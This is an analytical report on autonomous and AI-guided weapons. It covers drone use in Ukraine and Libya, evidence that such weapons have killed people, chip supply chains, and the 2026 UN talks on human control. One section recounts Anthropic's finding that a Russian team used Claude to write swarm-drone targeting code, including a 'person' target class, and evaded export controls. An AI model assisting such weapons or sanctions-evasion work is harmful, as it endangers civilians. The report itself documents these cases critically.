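Russia has also made terminal guidance routine. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya drone have basic AI, according to Bondar. The drone began as a garage project by civilian engineers, and the state paid to expand production after it proved effective at the front. It is made of foam and plywood and initially cost about $300, though versions with better cameras and a satellite link cost around $5,000. Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated loitering munition that costs around $50,000.

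Other Russian drones work in a similar way. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, the developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that entered serial production in May 2025, say that it strikes on its own after an operator chooses the target. A Lancet operator said in an interview that for the final approach he can switch on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job". Such claims need checking. When reports credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that a person had probably steered the final approach.

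The V2U drone is the main evidence for Bondar's conclusion that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have controlled them at least some of the time. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other communication system, but they did have a powerful small computer and software trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

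The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody was controlling the later drones in flight. On its own, it doesn't show that they chose their targets, because a drone without a link could fly to coordinates that its crew had entered. The recognition software makes it much more likely that the drones chose their own targets.

The case is weaker for the earlier V2Us. Bondar describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. She treats this as a collective decision by the drones. But drones of the same type recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. Bondar also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, which would let them coordinate without radio, though she says this cannot be confirmed.

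Russia seems to be testing independent target choice on other drones too. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July was a Molniya, which normally homes in on a target its operator has marked. A drone's model name therefore doesn't reliably indicate how autonomous it is.

There are no good public figures for how many such drones Russia uses. *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), a November AFP report carried by Gulf News, said that the kind of autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva were not yet widely used, but that analysts believed Russia had deployed them in Ukraine. This fits the other evidence, which indicates that AI steering is common on both sides and that Russia has probably used a small number of drones that choose their own targets.

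### Interceptor drones and ground robots

Ukraine also uses AI to shoot down Russian drones. It used to rely on heavy machine guns, missiles and jamming against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone. In August 2025, it began deploying interceptor drones with human pilots. By June 2026, AI-assisted interceptors had brought down dozens of Russian drones, according to *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026), a repost of a New York Times report. This is a small number in a war with mass drone attacks, but Ukraine expected it to rise quickly.

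Autonomy is more promising for intercepting drones than for attacking targets on the ground, because the software doesn't have to tell soldiers from civilians. A Shahed has nobody on board, few civilian aircraft look like it, and the sky is a plainer background than a village. A mistake can still be serious, since wreckage falls on whatever is below.

Ground robots are less advanced as weapons. Ukraine has used them mainly to carry supplies to infantry and evacuate people, because it needs to spare its soldiers as drones multiply, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. Ukraine wants many more armed robots to take pressure off the infantry, but has made limited progress. Fedorov called in September for an "Army of Robots". Soldiers can aim and fire armed robots by remote control, so people could still make every decision to shoot, even with a large robot army.

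### Ukraine's policy on human decisions

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, but it does not name the law or order. Ukraine's military also says it follows international humanitarian law. Such a rule would still allow terminal guidance as long as a person picks the target before the software takes over.

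Ukraine has experimented with full autonomy, either despite the rule or before it was introduced. Fedorov told the New York Times in July that Ukraine had tested an entirely autonomous system, and Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, has described a 2024 battlefield test of drones that hunted without supervision.

Kokhanovskyy thinks the rules should change. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a human only at the last step. He has a commercial interest in looser rules, but there is also a real military argument for them. If a person has to approve the target, the link to the drone must work until it has found one. A pilot can give that approval if the target comes into view before the jamming gets too strong. Otherwise the drone must turn back or is wasted, whereas a Russian V2U could keep searching.

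Ukraine also has a strong reason to keep the rule. It is fighting mostly on its own territory, so many of the civilians a drone might kill by mistake would be Ukrainian. Craigssmith considers this a real constraint, but thinks Russia's larger forces and heavy jamming still push Ukraine towards more autonomy. Russia is under less pressure to hold back, and its officials have argued for minimal restrictions on autonomous weapons.

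### Attack-drone software written with AI

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published evidence that a small team in Russia had used its model Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the team began in mid-May and wrote and tested the code with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Odoğlu's *Anthropic* (2026) summarised the Guardian's coverage of the finding on 12 September.

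The team wanted a group of FPV drones that could coordinate, select targets and detonate without a human decision. "Person" was one of the target classes. The developers collected Ukrainian combat footage online, sorted what it showed into "enemy" and "friendly", and used it to train a recognition model. They set the system to spare Russian equipment. Their demonstrations repeatedly used a strike point in Ukraine's eastern Donetsk region.

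The project was serious but still some way from a working weapon. The team ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. A simulation can show that the code runs, but not that the drones would find the right target through smoke. Anthropic reports no armed drone flights and no use in combat.

Anthropic thinks the developers were freelancers rather than a state body, and that they had ties to a regional university and did both civilian and military work. They claimed to have received money from Russia's Defence Ministry and two state-linked funding programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to the group were used only for ordinary freelance work. The developers got round the company's ban on users in Russia by routing their traffic through rented servers elsewhere. Anthropic banned the accounts.

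Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, said that a year earlier the models would not have been as good at improving drone or missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The case suggests that a small team can now attempt work that would once have needed many more programmers. It doesn't show that a beginner could build such a weapon, because the developers already had relevant expertise.

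Anthropic also described a separate group of Russian-speaking hackers whose methods and targets suggested state espionage. They used Claude in a campaign against Ukrainian and European organisations, during which they stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

### Civilian chips in military drones

A drone that has lost its radio link to jamming cannot send video to a data centre for analysis, so its recognition model must run on a small computer on board. Civilian robots, cameras and delivery drones need the same kind of computer, which ordinary electronics companies sell by the thousand.

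Investigators found one of these, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, in the Zaporizhzhia drone, and it has also turned up in the V2U and a Shahed. It costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs and told the New York Times that it sells the product to students, developers and startups, but not in Russia. Resellers offer it widely. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cited the case as a sign of how hard it is for the United States to keep technology from its adversaries.

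Bondar's study covers 705 parts from Russian drones that could support AI. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. Swiss companies made more than a fifth of the processors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all the parts.

These percentages are based on where each company has its headquarters, which may not be where it makes its chips. The study also counts every processor that could in theory run AI, so finding one in a drone doesn't prove that the drone used AI.

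China matters to Russia's chip supply much more as a transit route than as a manufacturer. After the full-scale invasion in 2022, direct exports of chips from Western and allied countries to Russia fell sharply, and shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. India was the next largest source of restricted technology in 2024, and its deliveries included servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. These data-centre servers are no use inside a drone, but they can train the models that drones carry.

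Anthropic found that a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had used Claude to look for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong that could supply European-made goods, including German magnetic sensors. The emails to suppliers hid who the end users were, while internal briefings described the purpose as evading European trade controls. Anthropic banned the account but noted that such activity is hard to spot because each request, for a price or a supplier's address, looks like ordinary business.

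## The evidence that autonomous weapons have killed people

The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, so by its definition such weapons have been killing people for generations. It is an open question whether newer weapons, mainly drones that search for their own targets, have killed anyone. Most of the evidence comes from three reported cases: the civil war in Libya in 2020, a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in about 2024, and a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

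An autonomous drone probably killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, though its software was searching for propane tanks. The Bakhmut account comes closest to describing drones that targeted people, but it relies on one man who was not there. UN investigators raised the possibility that drones operating autonomously had killed people in Libya, but they did not link any particular death to one.

### What would have to be shown

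To prove that an autonomous weapon killed someone, investigators would have to show that the weapon selected the target, that no human could intervene, and that the selection led to the death.

Only the software and settings used on a particular flight can show whether the drone or a pilot chose the target. A brochure or demonstration shows only what a drone can do, and many models can also fly under a pilot's control.

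Requiring that no human could intervene is stricter than the ICRC's definition, which also covers weapons that a supervisor can stop. The test is still useful because investigators can check it by searching wreckage for a radio, but wreckage can't show whether an operator with a working radio let the drone choose its target.

Linking a death to autonomous targeting is difficult at the front, where artillery and piloted drones are also killing people. The best evidence would be video of the strike. The lack of a data link shows that nobody was controlling the drone, but it also means the drone sent back no video, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) pointed out that such a drone may leave no operator logs either.

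The table applies these tests to the three cases.

| | Libya, 2020 | Bakhmut, about 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the weapon choose the target? | Possibly | Yes, if the account is true | Probably |
| Was it impossible for a human to intervene? | Possibly | Yes, if the account is true | Very probably |
| Did deaths follow from its choice? | No specific death reported | Plausible | Yes, though people chose the site |
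| What was it looking for? | Unknown | Apparently soldiers and vehicles | Propane tanks |
| Main witnesses | UN investigators | One drone maker | Ukrainian investigators and officials |
| Public physical evidence | Little beyond the drone's presence in Libya | None | Similar drones and their computers |

### Libya, 2020

In April 2019, forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord. Turkey supplied the government with weapons despite a UN arms embargo. In March 2020 the government began a counter-offensive, and by early June it had driven Haftar's forces away from the city.

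The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the embargo for the Security Council, reported that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives on to its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

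Kallenborn and Hambling were the first to report on the passage, according to *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). Headlines about killer robots soon followed.

The panel's wording is much less definite than the headlines. The "or" means the convoys may have been hit by the large, remotely piloted drones. "Remotely engaged" also suggests an operator at a distance. A drone programmed to attack without requiring a data link may still have had one. The passage gives no date, place or victim for any autonomous strike. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise noted that the panel did not say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone.

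The panel's report mentions "casualties", but the word probably refers to destroyed vehicles rather than deaths. The sentence comes directly after a mention of Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems and says that "these" suffered casualties even when they used optical sensors to avoid jamming, which describes the missile systems. Their crews may well have died too, but the panel did not say so. James Vincent, a journalist at The Verge, took the phrase to mean that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook.

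The panel said it had relied on corroborated evidence, although the pandemic restricted its travel. Its main concern was the embargo. It listed the Kargu-2 among Turkey's illegal transfers and said the drone was identified on 27 May 2020. To establish that violation, it had to show that the drone had come from Turkey, but not whether a person or software had chosen the targets. The footnote at the end of the paragraph on the retreat cites only a confidential source.

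Turkish officials and the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drones had attacked autonomously. According to The EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor (2021) that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya several times, but flew by themselves only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike. İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, said that Turkey could field the capability but attacked only targets it had fully identified, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*.

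All of them had an obvious reason to deny it, and the military sources were anonymous. STM had also advertised the drone's machine-learning software as effective against a "vehicle, person etc." Still, the denials concern how the drones were used, not what the drones could do, so they are consistent with everything the panel described.

Two specialists interviewed by The Verge disagreed about the passage. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, said the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that long-range missiles and howitzers had been used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's reading fits the text better. Kallenborn acknowledged that a Kargu-2 used autonomously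 "will look exactly like" one used manually.

### The test near Bakhmut, about 2024

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy, described a Ukrainian test to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The magazine published his account in June 2026. The test had taken place about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two heavily contested towns in eastern Ukraine.

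Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to an assigned section of the front, then switched to a mode in which they searched for and attacked targets, according to Glavnoe.in.ua, a Ukrainian news site. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, and nobody could watch the video. Piloted drones went to inspect the area afterwards. He said the quadcopters hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

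If this is accurate, the drones chose their targets and nobody could have stopped them. The evidence about the deaths is weaker, even by Kokhanovskyy's account. The piloted drones arrived after the attack, and an image of a body doesn't show when the soldier died or what killed him. To link the deaths to the attack, the unit would have needed footage of the same ground from shortly before it.

It is also unclear whether the drones targeted the soldiers, or attacked the truck and killed the soldiers in or beside it. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones find in the area "will be dead", which suggests that people were among the targets, but this loose description doesn't specify what the software was trained to recognise.

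Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test. He said a Ukrainian military unit had carried it out, so he was presumably repeating what others had told him. The accounts do not name the unit, and Small Wars Journal noted in August that the Ukrainian government had not confirmed the test and was unlikely to. The government's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, so confirming the test would be awkward.

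He also had a motive to tell the story. Officials at the same event said that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, and a successful test would help his side of that discussion. But the result he described, ten drones for about two soldiers and a truck, was too modest to help his case much, and he said that the method was never used more widely. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the army that keeping humans involved was more effective.

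Other evidence makes the story more believable without confirming it. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said the country is testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the independent Russian news site's summary of the New York Times investigation into the Zaporizhzhia strike. The summary added that no deaths had been reported from those tests.

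Tom's Hardware called Kokhanovskyy's interview the most compelling evidence yet that an AI had killed people at its sole discretion. It was the most direct claim, because someone connected with the weapon said it had happened. But no public footage, software or wreckage supports it. The obvious evidence to release would be the piloted drones' recordings, if the unit kept them.

The claim has since been repeated with more certainty. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, called the event the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat but added no evidence of its own.

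### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One of them exploded nearby and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported that AI had guided the drone, based on accounts from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, who had examined the wreckage of that drone and others that struck the city.

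According to these witnesses, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. As it approached, the software was to pick the final target, using what it had learned about how propane tanks look. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a building. It crashed into a wall and exploded, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

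The evidence that nobody could intervene is strong. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. A camera is of little use on a one-way drone that cannot transmit pictures, unless an onboard computer uses them. An operator could in principle have sent commands through a fibre-optic cable, but that would have required a spool, and neither Meduza nor The Insider, another Russian news site, mentioned one in the wreckage.

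The investigators relied on the drones' Nvidia computers to establish what the software was deciding, because the missing antenna could not show this. The data was not encrypted, so they could view stored images of the terrain, which the drones could use to stay on course. They also said the code showed which kinds of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack. This is better evidence than there is for either of the other cases, because it concerns the software in the drones themselves.

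Outsiders could check only part of this account. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two drones that had failed to explode. The reporters photographed the computer inside each, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But the same computer can run many programs, so the photographs don't confirm the target list. Meduza noticed that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

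The fatal drone was probably like the intact ones, because the whole group was flying without radio signals. Ukraine had also found similar wreckage before the attack, and said that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

Everyone who described the code was on the Ukrainian side, which benefits from showing that Russia uses reckless weapons. There is good reason, then, to want an independent laboratory to examine a copy of the computer's memory. The case for thinking that the investigators invented the code is weaker, especially as they showed reporters the machines it ran on.

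A more difficult objection is that people had already chosen the target. If the target was the petrol station, the software only chose where to hit it, much as terminal guidance might steer towards a battle tank's weak point. If the target was a propane tank, the software had to find an object that matched a general description, which is how the ICRC says an autonomous weapon works. The second interpretation seems better, because the operators had apparently not marked a particular propane tank. But the software made a narrow choice within a site that people had picked.

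This also affects how much the software contributed to the deaths. The drone exploded where it did because the software was steering it towards a target and the final approach failed. But a drone without recognition software, flying to the station's coordinates, could easily have killed the same people or more. The danger to them came mainly from the decision to attack a petrol station in a city.

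Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, The Insider reported. Semafor wrote that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both claims cover only Russian attacks, so neither rules out deaths in the Bakhmut test.

According to the OECD's AI-generated database entry on this case, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". The investigators, however, reported that people selected the station and that the drone missed its target.

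### Killing people and targeting people

A day after the New York Times report, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC said that no targeting of people had been confirmed. He would not discuss the Zaporizhzhia strike, so his reasoning has to be inferred from the distinction he drew between being killed by a weapon and being its target.

That distinction depends on the description that triggers the attack. In Zaporizhzhia it apparently described a propane tank, and the three people died because they were near the explosion. Gisel's statement would still be correct even if an independent laboratory confirmed every detail of the Ukrainian account.

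Bakhmut is different because the drones, if they did hunt soldiers, were targeting people. The statement holds there only because nobody has confirmed the test. Gisel did not explain what he would accept as confirmation. The evidence from Libya does not establish that an autonomous attack took place.

Anti-personnel mines complicate Gisel's statement because they are autonomous weapons that target people under the ICRC's own definition, and there is no doubt that they have been used. He presumably meant newer weapons that search for a target, though he did not say so.

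The distinction between people and objects would also be easy to exploit if it were the only rule. An army that wanted to kill the people in an area could program its drones to target cars. In 2021 the ICRC also proposed limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places without civilians, which would close that loophole. An attack on propane tanks at a city petrol station would violate both limits.

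The clearest proof that a drone had targeted people on its own would be the intact drone, with no radio and with software that included people as targets, together with footage of what it attacked.

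## Human judgement and control, and the limits proposed to secure it

The governments in the Geneva talks agree that humans must keep some control over autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether choices made before launch are enough. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could have recalled it, but people had chosen its destination and loaded the software it used to find propane tanks.

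### What control consists of

A commander controls an autonomous weapon by understanding how it behaves and the place where it will operate, limiting what it may do there, and being able to stop it.

To understand how a weapon behaves, its user needs to know what the software reacts to and how often it is wrong, in smoke and snow as well as on a test range. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots says that an adequate understanding of a system's effects is a key component of human control. The user also needs to know the place where the weapon will operate, because a tank-hunting drone is much less dangerous to civilians over an empty stretch of front than over a suburb full of bulldozers and rubbish trucks that it could mistake for tanks.

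Limits can cover the types of target, the area, the length of the mission and the number of strikes. The crew may stop the weapon by radio command, or a timer on board may disable it.

Strength in one of these can partly make up for weakness in another. A warship's crew may have no time to stop the ship's automatic gun, but they know that nothing civilian at sea flies like a missile. Ignorance of the weapon itself is harder to make up for. A rule that a drone may attack only tanks is of little use if nobody knows what else its software misidentifies as a tank.

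Armies can also place the human decision at different points. The main difference between an operator in the loop and one on the loop is that the first must approve an attack, while the second must intervene to stop one. People may also set limits before launch and have no further influence, which the Congressional Research Service calls "human out of the loop".

Requiring an operator to approve an attack doesn't always lead to the best-informed decision, even though it sounds like the strictest arrangement. An operator with ten seconds to look at a blurred image may know less about a target than a planner who has studied the area for a week.

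### Two phrases for human control

Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control". The phrase attracted wide support partly because it was vague. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog, noted that states had not agreed on a definition, although both advocates and opponents of the weapons accepted that some human control was necessary.

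Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that requiring "meaningful human control" over lethal force would in effect prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Governments that wanted to keep such weapons therefore had good reason to resist the phrase.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticised a Dutch approach that could leave a weapon without human restraint after deployment, especially among civilians. But they also thought a single strict rule for all weapons would be a mistake, because milder control might be enough for some defences against rockets and missiles.

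The GGE's drafts used a longer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" allows a navy to supervise its missile defences less closely than an army supervises a drone over a town. "Judgement" suits the United States, whose directive uses the word. "Control" gives supporters of a treaty a stricter requirement, because a person can exercise good judgement and still be unable to restrain the weapon.

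The United States nevertheless refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Pakistan's delegate later explained its objection to "care", saying that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act, according to the transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A commander who studies the maps diligently has taken care, even if the weapon then does something nobody could have prevented.

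At the final session the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could mean a machine controlling itself. This concern was plausible, because the United Kingdom had just argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Norway was also sceptical, but would accept the new order if the rest of the text preserved the substance of human control.

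### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons would include those that are too opaque to understand and those that change their own behaviour through learning.

For the second, the ICRC proposed wording in August that would prohibit developing or using any system triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The prohibition would apply to weapons "designed or used" in this way, so an army could not avoid it by setting a general-purpose drone to look for soldiers.

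The ICRC finds it hard to imagine such weapons being used in realistic combat without a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It also expects them to spread. Police forces might use them outside war, where the rules on force are much stricter, and armed groups or criminals might acquire them.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked for similar bans in November. His proposal covers weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The ICRC's wording might leave a loophole for drones programmed to attack cars, which the words "or in practice" might close.

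Under the ICRC's proposal, the remaining autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how or where people use them, and that can change while a weapon is in the air. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A tank remains a military object, although its crew may surrender.

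A military drawback of this restriction is that an autonomous drone could not attack a civilian pickup truck carrying ammunition, even though a human pilot lawfully could.

The other restrictions, much like those in the 2023 joint appeal, limit duration, area, situation and scale of force, and require human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. Each limit reduces the chance that the situation will differ from what the commander expected. A drone that searches a square 20 kilometres across for three hours covers 100 times the area, for 12 times as long, as one that searches a square two kilometres across for 15 minutes. If civilians appear at the same rate everywhere, 1,200 times as many can be expected to appear during the larger mission.

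The ICRC has not proposed a maximum area or flight time, because suitable limits depend on the weapon and the place. The lack of fixed limits makes its restrictions workable for many kinds of weapon, but a state could claim to respect them while setting very loose limits.

### What the September 2026 report requires

The GGE on LAWS adopted its final report by consensus at the end of its last session. The report's non-binding elements include prohibitions that mostly restate existing law. In December 2025, the group had provisionally agreed to prohibit using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, using weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances, and directing weapons at civilians. Peru praised the prohibitions in the revised draft of 3 September, the day before the session was scheduled to end,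 according to a UN transcript.

The December draft also listed measures to secure human control:

- A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks.
- No significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon itself, including through learning during the mission.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.
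- A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

States weakened several of these limits in 2026. The restriction to military objects had been removed by July, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored in a stronger form, covering only objects that are military by nature. In den Bosch's proposed wording at the final session no longer mentioned the number of attacks. Norway wanted to restore it because a commander can apply such a limit in practice, for example by allowing a drone two strikes and then requiring a new authorisation.

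On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to that day's UN transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and New Zealand were among the delegations that regretted the deletion.

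The final report also leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and any reference to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

The last of these cuts affects control most directly. In another UN transcript, one delegation had complained that the terms have separate technical meanings, and that what matters is whether a system is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. The report still requires that people be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to in den Bosch's summary in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But without the technical terms, it gives engineers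 much less to test a weapon against.

The requirement for control does not make every uncontrollable weapon illegal. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that a November 2024 draft banned the use of systems without human judgement and control. The later drafts only required control. In its January 2026 *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack such control. A commander could not meet the requirement with such a weapon, so a prohibition would make the most practical difference before anyone uses it, when a company builds it or a state exports it.

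The table compares the ICRC's proposal with the September report. In describing the result, neither the chair nor Human Rights Watch mentioned the ICRC's two main additions, a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

| Issue | ICRC's proposal | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL |
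| Weapons that target people | Ban on development and use | No specific ban reported |
| Lawful types of target | Only objects military by nature | No such limit reported |
| Human control | Control over the effects of each attack | "Control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law |
| Predictability and reliability | Required | References removed |
| Design and development | Covered | References removed |

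The report and the ICRC agree that humans must be able to anticipate what a weapon will do. But the ICRC would set some limits in advance, including a ban on drones that hunt people, while the report relies mainly on commanders applying existing law to each case. Under the report, a soldier's protection from such a drone would therefore depend on the attacking commander's judgement.

### The case against constant supervision

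Several states warned at the final session that a demand for control could turn into a demand for constant supervision. Singapore's delegate gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds. The delegate said that a human could not intervene meaningfully in that time, and that constant control would contradict the notion of autonomy.

Israel added that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Canada likewise said control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record on the last evening that the report should not be read as requiring constant direct control or setting a new legal standard.

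They are right about air defence, and supporters of stronger rules largely conceded the point. Norway and Pakistan both backed wording that did not require human control to be constant or direct. The ICRC said the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but humans must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

States disagreed mainly about what else commanders must do after judging an attack lawful. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore took this to mean constant control. Norway read it more narrowly, as requiring that a human be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon if the law requires one after launch.

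States also disagreed about whether the control measures were compulsory. Israel wanted them introduced with "where appropriate", as practical tools for particular situations, and Canada also did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The ICRC replied that all of them were necessary, even if the details varied, and that they already reflected how armies use existing autonomous weapons. The ICRC has the better argument, because its list does not specify numerical limits. An army that could not set any limit on a weapon's area or duration of operation would have trouble explaining how it controlled the weapon's effects.

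### A drone that loses its link

Suppose a crew sends a drone to hunt tanks inside a five-kilometre square, and jamming cuts the link ten minutes later.

If jamming cuts the link to a drone that needs approval for each strike, the crew keeps control, but the drone cannot attack until the link returns. If the crew was only supervising, the drone can continue attacking, constrained only by the limits set at launch, and the crew can no longer stop it. The crew therefore has to decide before take-off whether a drone that loses its link should return, disable itself or keep searching for targets.

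Suppose the commander learns that refugees have entered the square. Under Norway's reading of the Irish proposal, the commander must be able to act on this information, but cannot do so after the link is lost unless the drone was set to break off when the link failed. Under Israel's position, the limits set before launch would carry more weight. Under the December draft, self-destruction was an acceptable alternative to deactivation, so a drone with a one-hour timer might qualify even if nobody could recall it during that hour.

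In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, described three ways to deal with decisions that arise after a weapon is launched. The weapon can return control to a human, but jamming prevents this. It can make the legal assessment itself, but weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely considered beyond current systems. Or it can break off whenever an attack would require an assessment it cannot make.

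Breaking off the attack is the most realistic choice, and the Harpy does a simple version of this when the radar it is homing in on stops transmitting. A tank-hunting drone would have to detect nearby civilians, and even a parked car or a house that the explosion might damage, and break off if it found any. It would therefore give up many attacks that a human could lawfully make.

Launch limits may be enough for a short flight over ground that the commander has good reason to believe is free of civilians. They become less convincing the longer and farther the drone flies, because the commander's information gets older and the drone has more chances to encounter something unexpected.

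### An operator who approves within seconds

If software proposes targets and an operator has 20 seconds to accept or reject each one, the operator can get through 180 an hour, and a human will nominally have approved every strike.

The danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

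Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asking about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more confident in the software without making them better at catching its mistakes.

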